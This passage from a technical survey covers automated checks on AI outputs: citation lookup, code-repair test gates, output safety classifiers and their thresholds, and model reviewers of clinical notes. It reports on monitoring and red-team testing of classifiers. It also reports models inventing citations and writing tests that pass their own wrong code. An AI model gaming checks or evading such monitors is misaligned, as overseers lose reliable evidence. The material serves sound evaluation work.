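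Rounding complicates checking numbers against stored results. Nam and colleagues extracted 136 numerical claims from three manuscripts and looked for each in the stored results tables. They found an exact match for 74 (54%). Another 48 were rounded or derived from a value in the tables, and they could not trace the other 14. A gate that required exact matches would have stopped nearly half of the claims, most of them legitimate. A looser gate has to allow for rounding without accepting small errors.

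Even an exact match can mislead if the program only checks that the number appears somewhere in the tables. A sentence that gives the control group's death rate as the treatment group's would pass.

### Looking up a citation

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a procedure for looking up references. If a reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, the program retrieves the title registered under it and counts a match if that title is at least 85% similar to the cited one. If there is no match, the program tries the reference's identifier on the preprint server arXiv, then searches for the work in Crossref and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly publications. It records "not found" only if every search finished and no title was at least 50% similar. If a database failed to respond and nothing else matched, it records "not checked".

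This caution came from a mistake in the first version of the paper, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. The program had read the references from PDF files. Where the PDF lost the space after a DOI, the program looked up the DOI with the next word attached and labelled the result a hallucination. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. Of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms, 652 were real works that the new procedure verified, 208 matched no reference in the papers, and none was a fabrication. When İlter read the references from the authors' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 were fabricated, or 0.14%.

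Those 13 fabrications were hard to find automatically. Nine combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv identifier of a well-known paper called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checked whether the identifier existed would have accepted it. The automatic search put 49 references in its two most suspicious categories, and only five of the 13 were among them, a precision of about 10%. The catch rate was at most 38%, because İlter did not read the 8,645 references that had passed, which may include more fabrications.

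Ready-made tools have trouble in both directions. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand. The 33 problematic ones included wrong titles, authors and DOIs as well as works nobody could find. Their counts give these rates:

| Tool | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
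| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged sound references as often as problematic ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart on this material. RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but if 1% of references were problematic, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to badly extracted references, incomplete catalogues and limits on database access, and they recommend checking every flag by hand.

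A test that contains only fabricated citations would not expose this problem. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports on such a test and acknowledges that a tool that flagged every citation would have scored perfectly.

The catalogue also has to cover the kind of work being checked. Crossref, for example, is a poor place to look for a court ruling. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) searched three scholarly catalogues and CourtListener, a database of US court opinions, to make sure that certain works did not exist.

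### Rule-based gates and a general reviewer

To test their gates, Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects, one at a time, in copies of AI-generated manuscripts and their accompanying files. The gates found all 27. A language model asked to list every problem it could find reported 11.

Nam and colleagues designed the gates around errors that had recurred in earlier medical-writing projects, and the defects they planted belonged to the same classes. They scored each planted defect by whether the one gate meant for it gave the right signal. The result shows that the gates work as designed but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not measure what share of the errors in a new manuscript the gates would catch.

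| Kind of defect | Planted | Found by gates | Found by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and missing analyses | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions beyond the study's design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style conventions and analysis code | 14 | 14 | 2 |

More than half of the planted defects were in the last group, where the comparison is least fair to the model. Nine of these broke style conventions, such as a limit on dashes, that a general reviewer has no reason to treat as errors. The other five were in the analysis code, and most of them did not show in the text the model read. The model found nine of the other 13 defects, and two of its four misses were in the bibliography file. It had only one attempt with one prompt.

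The test left out two defects that matter a great deal in practice, an invented DOI and a wrong author list, because checking them requires a live database. The 27 out of 27 result therefore doesn't show how well citation lookup works. The first author, who is also the main developer of the gates, judged whether the flags on the original manuscripts were correct.

Those manuscripts also provide some evidence beyond the planted defects. One gate flagged a conclusion about patients' future health in a study that had observed them only once, and the authors reworded the conclusion. Another gate wrongly reported that a study hadn't adjusted for a confounding factor. Its rule relied on the study's first table grouping patients by exposure, but the table grouped them by outcome. Rerunning the gate would repeat the error, because a rule gives the same verdict every time.

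### Compiling and testing code

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines code that runs but returns the wrong result. It uses programs that needed repair after an upgrade to the software they run on, which was Python, Node.js or the database program SQLite. Some upgrades cause obvious failures, for instance by removing a function, while others change results silently. One Python upgrade made the function that adds up numbers slightly more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger.

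In an earlier stage of the project, a gate that checked only whether the program ran and returned data of the right form released 80% of wrong repairs. The main study covered 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes, and its gate also required the correct result on a set of test inputs. Each repair was a combination of prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair, not only those a model chose. They counted a repair as wrong if it failed on hidden inputs.

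With typical inputs, the gate released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The researchers then added one input for each task, written from the release note to test the documented change, and the share fell to 6.5%. The gate blocked 1.0% of correct repairs in both cases. In the ledger task, for example, even the unrepaired program gave the expected total on the typical input, and only the added input exposed the difference.

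The 41.0% depends on which wrong repairs were on the list. A larger set of fragments added many repairs that were obviously wrong. With that set, 27.8% of the wrong repairs were released after checks on typical inputs, and 4.5% when the extra input was added. The extra input also helped when models wrote whole programs. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the share of wrong programs released fell from 51.7% to 11.4%. For the more capable GPT-5.6-luna, it fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. This estimate is rough because the model produced just 23 wrong programs that ran, but its rarer mistakes seem to be harder to catch.

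One input tests a single point in the range of behaviour that changed. Chen and colleagues also examined 297 wrong repairs, which they selected for looking right on typical inputs. Of these, 31 passed the test with the extra input, including some with a nearly correct threshold. A test with three inputs written by a separate model passed 24, but only ten repairs passed both tests.

### Who writes the tests

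The separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, received the requirement, the relevant part of the release note, a typical input with its old result, and the checks on the output. It did not receive the program, the possible repairs or the hidden inputs. For each task, it could propose up to three new inputs. A script then ran the old program on the old software with each proposed input and discarded those that caused an error or gave varying results. For the rest, it saved the old program's result as the expected one, so the expected results did not depend on the model's judgment.

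With these inputs, the gate released 7.0% of wrong repairs, nearly as few as with the researchers' own input. Three of the inputs happened to be identical to hidden ones, and without those three the gate released 9.0%.

The gate worked less well when the model could exclude inputs from the check. The researchers asked the model to mark any input for which the old result should no longer apply, and the gate left those inputs out. It then released 15.7% of wrong repairs, because the model tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change. The old program is also an imperfect standard, because some of its results depend on features that no longer exist. Another model's inputs included such cases, which no correct repair could pass.

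A programmer who misunderstands a requirement may build the same misunderstanding into the tests. Someone who thinks the more accurate total is an improvement will leave the ledger program unchanged and write a test that expects the new total, and the test will pass.

The study found mixed evidence that this happens with models. gpt-oss-20b's test inputs let through 33.9% of its own wrong repairs, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.6-luna's inputs. However, the weaker models also wrote fewer valid tests. On the 21 tasks where every model wrote at least one valid test, the models' tests let through 16.1% of their own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models'. On these tasks, the test writer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it had also written the repair.

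This comparison could detect only part of the problem. The expected results came from the old program, so a misreading could affect the choice of inputs but not those results. When models wrote whole programs, they also supplied the expected results for their own tests. Of GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs, 15 passed both the typical input and the model's own tests. The same misreading may have affected both the program and its tests, but weak tests could also explain this. Self-written tests also rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs because the model had stated the wrong expected results.

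### When an exact check is enough

An exact check is the better choice when a question has a definite answer outside the text and a program can find it. For example, a model's opinion on whether a web address works is a guess, but a program can usually find out by sending a request to the address.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a link checker written in 83 lines of code. If a page is missing, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Finding a copy means that the page once existed, while finding none suggests that the model invented the address. When the models could use the checker to correct their own answers, the share of links that failed fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

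Between 10% and 20% of links remained "unknown", often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Most of these probably worked, since a real browser could open the page, or at least confirm that it existed, for 89% of a sample. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept returning addresses that the checker had flagged. Rao and colleagues tested the checker as a tool that the model could ignore, whereas a gate would have blocked those answers.

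A working link can give false assurance that a claim is sound. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Deciding whether a page supports a claim requires interpretation, so the researchers used a model they had calibrated against human review. The model counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

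The share of supported claims can also fall while most links still work. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on search tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, but more than 92% of its links still worked, so a team that monitored only the links would have missed the drop.

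## Classifiers that screen outputs for forbidden content

Developers screen outputs with safety classifiers, which are models that label an output as allowed or forbidden under a written policy. They can't simply look up each output because no list contains every forbidden answer. The label depends on the type of content, not on whether it is true, so a safety classifier would pass a clinical note that describes an examination that never happened. Some policies do have a category for misinformation, but without sources, a classifier can judge a claim only by its wording and by what the classifier learned in training.

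### From a written policy to a decision

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for finance, medicine and law. Their policy lists 13 categories of harm, such as fraud, privacy violations and unqualified professional advice. To get examples, they collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write harmful requests around them. Other models wrote answers and refusals. They also drew harmless questions on the same subjects from ordinary Wikipedia articles, so that the classifier would not learn to treat every technical term as a sign of harm.

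Three models from different developers then assigned each example to a category of harm or to "unharmful". The researchers kept an example only if at least two of the three models assigned it to the same category. One model labelled a response explaining how to profit from delays in price updates between currency markets as fraud, while the other two treated it as a legitimate trading strategy. The written policy doesn't settle a case like this, so the classifier learns whatever label the models assign.

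Choi and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 56,653 examples, including real conversations and examples written by people. The model labels a request and its response each as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as a score. Whoever runs the classifier chooses a threshold, and any response that scores above it counts as forbidden.

Operators choose separately what to do when a classifier flags an output. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a guard with a different threshold for each category of harm. When a score crosses its threshold, the application can log it, interrupt the response or steer the model towards a different answer. An operator could, for example, only log insults but stop weapon instructions at once.

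A classifier that enforces one policy well can be useless for another. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.6% on the ExpGuard test responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The service looks for categories such as hate and violence, and bad financial advice in polite language contains neither.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores five forbidden and ten permitted responses. The forbidden ones get 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20. The permitted ones get 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and six scores below 0.10.

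| Threshold | Forbidden responses missed | Permitted responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.10 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 10 |

No threshold classifies every response correctly, because one permitted response scored higher than three forbidden ones. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden responses but also blocks more permitted ones, and only a better classifier can reduce both errors at once.

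The same trade-off appears in ExpGuard's results on responses. Choi and colleagues report the catch rate with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1% and at 5%. They also report both rates at the default setting. The overall figures are averages across the three fields.

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Catch rate overall | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 1% | 64.2% | 83.3% | 42.7% | 66.7% |
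| Looser limit | 5% | 86.6% | 97.2% | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| Default | 6.8% | 89.5% | 95.6% | 79.9% | 92.9% |

An operator willing to wrongly block no more than one acceptable answer in a hundred would therefore miss more than a third of harmful responses overall, and more than half of those in medicine.

The 1% figures are also imprecise. The published percentages imply that the test had about 200 sound responses in finance, 190 in medicine and 120 in law. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one or two in each field, and the catch rate depends heavily on how high a few sound responses happened to score.

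Comparing classifiers at their default thresholds can be misleading. At those settings, ExpGuard's F1 on responses was 92.7%, compared with 77.4% for WildGuard, an earlier general-purpose guard. Much of that gap arises because WildGuard blocks far less readily by default. It wrongly flagged only 1.1% of sound responses but missed 37.1% of harmful ones. When both were set to wrongly flag 1% of sound responses, each caught 64.2% of harmful ones, and WildGuard did better in medicine and law. At 5%, ExpGuard caught 86.6% and WildGuard 82.0%.

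The labels are another weak point. Bank employees who co-wrote the paper checked the finance examples and agreed almost perfectly with the models' labels on responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.98). However, their screen already showed the models' label, which may have influenced them. No doctors or lawyers checked the examples from the other two fields.

### Finished responses and streams

A classifier that scores a finished response can consider the whole text, but if an application displays text as the model generates it, the reader sees any forbidden passage before the classifier has scored it. A streaming classifier produces new scores as the model generates the response. PGuard can do this every ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

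The Alibaba team replayed PGuard's scores for the unsafe responses that PGuard had detected in several benchmarks, and found that it had flagged 86.3% of them within the first 10% of the text and 92.3% within the first 20%. These percentages exclude the unsafe responses that PGuard missed. Early detection may also be easier in benchmarks, where a harmful answer often starts on the forbidden subject immediately, than in a long answer that becomes harmful near the end.

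Scoring a response repeatedly as it streams raises the chance of a false alarm, because one high score is enough to stop the response. If a classifier scored each response 50 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would stop about 5% of acceptable responses. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring scores are correlated, but it is still a reason not to stop a response over a single token's score.

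Training is also harder. A label usually applies to a whole exchange, whereas a streaming classifier has to judge each unfinished part. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how researchers at Anthropic dealt with this. During training, they averaged the raw scores z over the last M tokens:

average score at token t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

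This way, one odd token can't make a whole response look harmful. The training also gave more weight to the tokens most relevant to the verdict, so the classifier could treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the response became harmful later.

The more elaborate versions of PGuard keep a summary of the earlier text. One uses running averages of the form

m_t = αh_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}

where h_t is the main model's internal state at token t and α controls how quickly older text fades from the average. With a main model of nine billion parameters, PGuard's average F1 on responses was 79.5% without any memory, 83.3% with running averages and 86.0% with a small recurrent network, which learns what to retain.

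### Separate guards and guards that reuse the main model's work

A separate guard model has to process the request and response again from the beginning, which takes extra memory and computation. But it works with any main model, including one the operator can reach only over the internet.

The alternative is to use the internal states that the main model computes anyway. The simplest version is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the internal state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

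p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains the weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but developers need access to the main model's internals and have to train a new probe for each model.

PGuard follows the same principle with a more complex design. It combines the internal states from several layers of the main model, weighting them differently from token to token, and leaves the main model itself unchanged. On a main model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced the amount of text generated per second by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the version and input length.

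In a separate comparison on the same hardware at full load, *PGuard* reports that serving text with its guard cost 1.036 times as much as serving it with the unguarded model. Adding a separate large guard model instead raised the cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model, though this ratio would be lower for a small guard next to a very large main model. The average F1 scores were 84.8% for PGuard and 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-Gen, one of the separate guards.

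The saving came with more false alarms in some tests. On harmless responses from two collections designed to provoke needless refusals, the best version of PGuard wrongly flagged 4.2%, while Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 1.6% and WildGuard 0.3%. A second model can therefore be worth running for an operator who gets many harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

PGuard can also screen conversations that include pictures. The version with the recurrent network averaged an F1 of 79.8% on text responses to requests with images, compared with 86.0% on text alone, on different benchmarks. These tests cover images that users send and do not measure how well a classifier screens images or video that a model generates.

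### Specialised guards and general models

The developers of a guard usually choose what to compare it with. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a comparison by researchers who don't sell guards. Its benchmark for outputs has 1,000 harmful and 300 benign request-response pairs. The harmful pairs are divided equally among ten categories, from self-harm to privacy violations. The researchers tested 23 systems, most of them five times.

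Some of the systems were specialised guards, trained to detect harmful content. The others were general language models with a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. These eight systems give an idea of the range:

| System | Type | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per response | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
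| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| OpenAI moderation | Specialised | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 | Free |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Specialised | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | $0.03 |

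The first five did not differ significantly in catch rate, but they did differ in false alarms, speed and cost. Ministral 3B, a small general model, was the cheapest of the five but wrongly flagged about one in 14 sound responses. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms, but it took more than eight times as long as Qwen3Guard and cost about 11 times as much.

The clearest advantage of the specialised guards is speed. The median specialised guard was about five times faster than the median general model. Part of this gap is because the researchers ran many of the guards on their own hardware but reached the general models over a network. Among systems reached over a network, the specialised guards were still about three times faster.

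Cost depends more on how an operator runs a system than on its type. When the researchers processed many responses together, the cost per 1,000 responses fell from $0.086 to $0.011 for Qwen3Guard and from $0.243 to $0.003 for PolyGuard-Qwen. Processing responses together is easier with a large backlog than when a single user is waiting for an answer.

Overall catch rates hide differences between categories. On average, the 23 systems caught 95.3% of responses about physical harm and 93.4% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They caught only 77.9% of responses about scams and other manipulation, and 71.5% in a category that covers plagiarism, academic dishonesty and spam. Differences in policy may explain part of this, because letting through help with plagiarism counts as a miss even if a system's developers never meant it to block such help.

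The wording of the instruction affects the general models' accuracy. In a preliminary test on requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time with the short instruction and 84.5% with a longer one. GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% with the short instruction to 86.1% with one longer version and 89.8% with another. Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every general model, so some could do better with an instruction suited to them.

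A vendor can also change a system without telling its users. Lakera Guard caught a larger share of harmful responses than in a run six months earlier, by 7.8 percentage points, but its false-alarm rate on requests also rose, from 16.0% to 20.3%. The researchers think a vendor update is the most likely cause.

### What the benchmark leaves unknown about ordinary traffic

Several systems raised no false alarms on the 300 benign pairs. At 95% confidence, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, or 13,000 wrongly blocked answers per million benign ones. Showing that a system's false-alarm rate is no more than 0.05% would require testing it on about 6,000 benign responses with no false alarms.

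The benign pairs were also easy because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist asking about poisons. They expect such cases to increase false alarms for both types of system but did not measure by how much.

Other tests suggest that the increase could be large. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the benign pairs in BELLS-O, but *PGuard* reports that the same model flagged 3.9% of responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For PolyGuard-Qwen, the share rose from 0.3% to 10.4%. The Alibaba team treats these conversations as benign, so if some contained harmful material, the true false-alarm rates are lower.

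A test set without borderline cases can make a strict setting appear to have no drawbacks. Qwen3Guard labels responses "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". It caught 95.8% of the harmful pairs when the researchers counted controversial responses as harmful, and 88.8% when they did not. The strict setting produced no false alarms, but the benign pairs were all clear-cut. An operator with many users in medicine or security might see false alarms on borderline content.

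Synthetic data adds further uncertainty. Models wrote all the responses in this part of BELLS-O, and another model paraphrased them. The researchers introduced paraphrasing after a suspicious result in an early run on requests. A small Mistral model had caught about 97% of the harmful requests, many of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers had the synthetic requests paraphrased, the small model's catch rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' results barely changed. The small model had apparently recognised something in the related model's style.

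The researchers had no human-written responses for comparison, so they could only assume that paraphrasing had worked on the responses too. The paraphrasing also removed some hedges and cautions from the harmful responses, which may have made them easier to detect than the half-compliant answers a commercial model might give. One researcher read 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs to check that they made sense, fitted their category and contained explicit harmful content. The researchers did not check whether the harmful claims were correct, because the systems under test classify content and do not verify facts.

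Finally, 77% of the pairs in the test are harmful. Ministral 3B flagged about 961 pairs correctly and 21 wrongly, a precision of 98%. As with the rare defects discussed earlier, precision would be far lower in traffic where almost every response is harmless. The test pairs are also nearly all in English and have no earlier conversation, so the test doesn't measure how a guard handles other languages or a subject that develops over many turns.

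### Wrongful refusals and added computing in production

A developer with access to production traffic can directly measure how often a classifier flags it. Anthropic's first system of this kind refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computing, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on that system, estimated the added computing by drawing 1,000 exchanges at random from production traffic and averaging the number of tokens each classifier would have to process. The estimate therefore depends on how long users' requests and the model's answers were at the time.

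The newer system, which the company described in January 2026, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic but did not block anything. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, compared with the 3,800 exchanges the first system would have refused. Some of the flags may have been justified, so the rate of wrongful flags could be lower.

This rate is not directly comparable with the rates for the guards in BELLS-O. Anthropic's classifiers enforce a narrow policy about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary conversations come near those topics. A guard that also covers insults, fraud and sexual content has many more chances to make mistakes.

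A response can look harmless by itself and still be harmful as an answer to a particular question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on requests and responses with a single classifier that evaluates both together. It used about 50% more compute than the separate checks.

Adding a first classifier that used less compute reduced the average compute per exchange. It screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the second classifier. The first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, so if the second uses 1 unit, the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A flag from the first classifier led only to a check by the second, so the first could have a low threshold for flagging without causing many refusals.

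In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening, and a probe combined with a separate classifier does the second. This uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the single classifier needs. If the single classifier added about one and a half times the original 23%, the new system adds slightly under 1%. This estimate is rough because it combines measurements from two papers that used different models.

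The reduction in flags did not come simply from tolerating more harmful content. People paid to defeat the safeguards spent more than 1,700 hours on the tests, and the final system was the most resistant of those compared. No one found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These tests measure resistance to determined attackers, not the share of harmful responses the system would catch in ordinary use.

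*PGuard* includes a similar two-stage test. PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A separate reasoning model then reviewed the flagged responses and reduced the share blocked to 0.056%, or 16 responses. Because the second model saw only flagged responses, it could correct false alarms but could not catch anything PGuard had missed. It would also have much more to review in real conversations, since other versions of PGuard flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of responses on WildChat, at least 20 times the share on Alpaca.

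## Language models that review accuracy and completeness

A safety classifier compares an output with a policy, but a reviewer judging accuracy and completeness has to compare the output with its sources, such as the transcript behind a clinical note or the results behind a research paper. A program can do this for exact figures, but it can't easily detect that "no shortness of breath" and "denies dyspnoea" mean the same thing. A model reviewer, a language model instructed to look for faults, usually can.

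### Checking one claim at a time

The simplest model reviewer gets the draft, its sources and one open request, such as "list any errors in this note". A more careful procedure has four steps:

1. The model splits the draft into single claims. "She takes ibuprofen for cramps and has no allergies" contains three: she takes ibuprofen, it is for cramps, and she has no allergies.
2. For each claim, the model looks for the passage in the source that bears on it.
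3. The model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. If the patient said the ibuprofen was for headaches, the source contradicts the claim about cramps. If nobody mentioned allergies, the claim that she has none is unsupported.
4. A rule turns the labels into a decision. It might block any draft with a contradicted claim and escalate any draft with an unsupported one.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that splits the draft into claims, since one false claim is easy to overlook among many correct ones. The system copies each claim word for word because a model that paraphrased the claims might silently correct a mistake and then check the corrected version.

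Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, traces fact-by-fact checking to FActScore (2023), which split long answers into single facts and checked each against a knowledge source. SAFE (2024) added searches for evidence.

All the claims come from the draft, so this procedure doesn't check for anything the draft left out. Zhang measured the consequences by having models compare answers with a reference answer. Half of the answers were exact copies of the reference. In the TruthfulQA dataset, the rest were wrong, typically common misconceptions. In the ASQA dataset, the rest contained only half of the reference's content. The table shows how often three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite) chose the right label.

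| Method | Wrong answers (TruthfulQA) | Incomplete answers (ASQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer as a whole | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% |
| Split the answer into claims | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% |
| Split the reference into claims | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% |
| Split both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% |

The models nearly always accepted the exact copies, so a score of 55% on ASQA means they accepted most of the incomplete answers too. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims, but 87% when it split the reference and looked for each part in the answer. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the answer as a whole. Splitting both the answer and the reference in one request used even more tokens and recognised fewer incomplete answers than splitting the reference alone.

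The result depends on how strictly the labels treat missing content. Zhang's hand labels for 60 answers were more lenient about missing details, and against those labels, splitting the answer worked better than judging it as a whole. A reviewer therefore needs to split the source only if the output's owner counts an omission as a defect, as the owner of a clinical note normally would.

### Eight reviewers and 500 pairs of clinical notes

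The omission study by Fox and colleagues tests the open request in detail. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one known fault. In 298 copies they removed the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. They excluded five pairs from consultations used to develop prompts, leaving 495 pairs from 112 consultations.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, with reasoning turned off and answer length limited, to match what they thought would be practical in a working system. They tested every combination of three choices: whether the instruction covered accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether the model gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times with the results combined.

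The paired columns below show results for paired scoring, where chance is 50%, and the last two columns show those for single notes.

| Instruction | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content, paired | Omissions, paired | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
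| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired results were 79% to 94% for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. When the model gave each single note one score for accuracy and completeness together, it flagged 58.7% of notes with added or altered content. It flagged only 4.7% of notes with an omission, slightly below the 5.7% rate for sound notes.

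Serious omissions were only a little easier to find than minor ones. The best design ranked the note with the omission lower in 68.3% of pairs when the missing fact was critical, and in 56.8% when it was minor.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar gap in two of the designs, ranking 95% to 96% of pairs correctly for added or altered content and 55% to 68% for omissions. It did better than GPT-5.4 on single notes. When it gave one score for both accuracy and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the sound ones. Users can't turn its reasoning off completely, so the better result may come from the model or from the extra reasoning.

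### Why omissions are hard to find

An omission gives a reviewer no sentence to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with answer keys. Suppose a key lists "fast" and "rapid" as words that mean "quick". A reviewer can check that both belong there, but the results would be the same whether or not "swift" was missing. To find the gap, the reviewer has to think of "swift", which the key's writer failed to do. Even a reviewer that never misjudged a word could not establish that the key was complete by checking its entries. If it knew how many entries there should be, it could tell that one was missing, but not which one.

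Chen and colleagues gave three models 240 such keys in three versions: correct, with two wrong words added, and with two valid words removed. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words, but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, restored 37.5% of the missing words, largely because it suggested more words. It proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to each correct key, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the answers came from WordNet, a dictionary database that lacks some real synonyms.

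A reviewer checking clinical notes for omissions has an advantage, because the transcript contains the missing fact. But the transcript also contains many details that a good note may leave out, and an open request doesn't specify which ones to look for. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench (2025), a test in which models had trouble identifying deleted parts of a document even when given both the original and the shortened version. Placing a marker at each gap restored much of the lost performance, which suggests that the models need something to attend to. A reviewer can't add such markers without already having found the omissions. The weakness may be specific to models, because physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

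### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

In the table above, asking about completeness as well as accuracy raised the paired result for omissions by 5.2 percentage points on average. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no added 5.3 points, and asking eight times added 3.6. None of these changes made the reviewer usable on single notes. The yes/no designs that covered completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of the sound ones, so they had mostly become more likely to flag any note.

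Voting helps when a reviewer's mistakes vary between attempts. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same missing fact, eight attempts give much the same answer as one.

Fox and colleagues also tried changing the instructions for a reviewer that their company uses in production. The original instructions said that omissions were not errors, and the reviewer flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission. Deleting that statement lowered the share to 13.1%, while adding an explicit request to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the sound notes, so the added request helped without increasing false alarms, but the reviewer still missed about three-quarters of the notes with an omission.

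Finally, they used GEPA, a method that tests a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. Starting from the best of the eight designs, GEPA improved the paired result by 0.4 points on 47 consultations not used in the search, far less than the variation between identical runs. Another search, for a reviewer that checks one fact at a time, gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose which rewrites to keep. On the other 47, the winning prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the original, so a team that had looked only at the first 20 would have adopted a prompt that brought no benefit.

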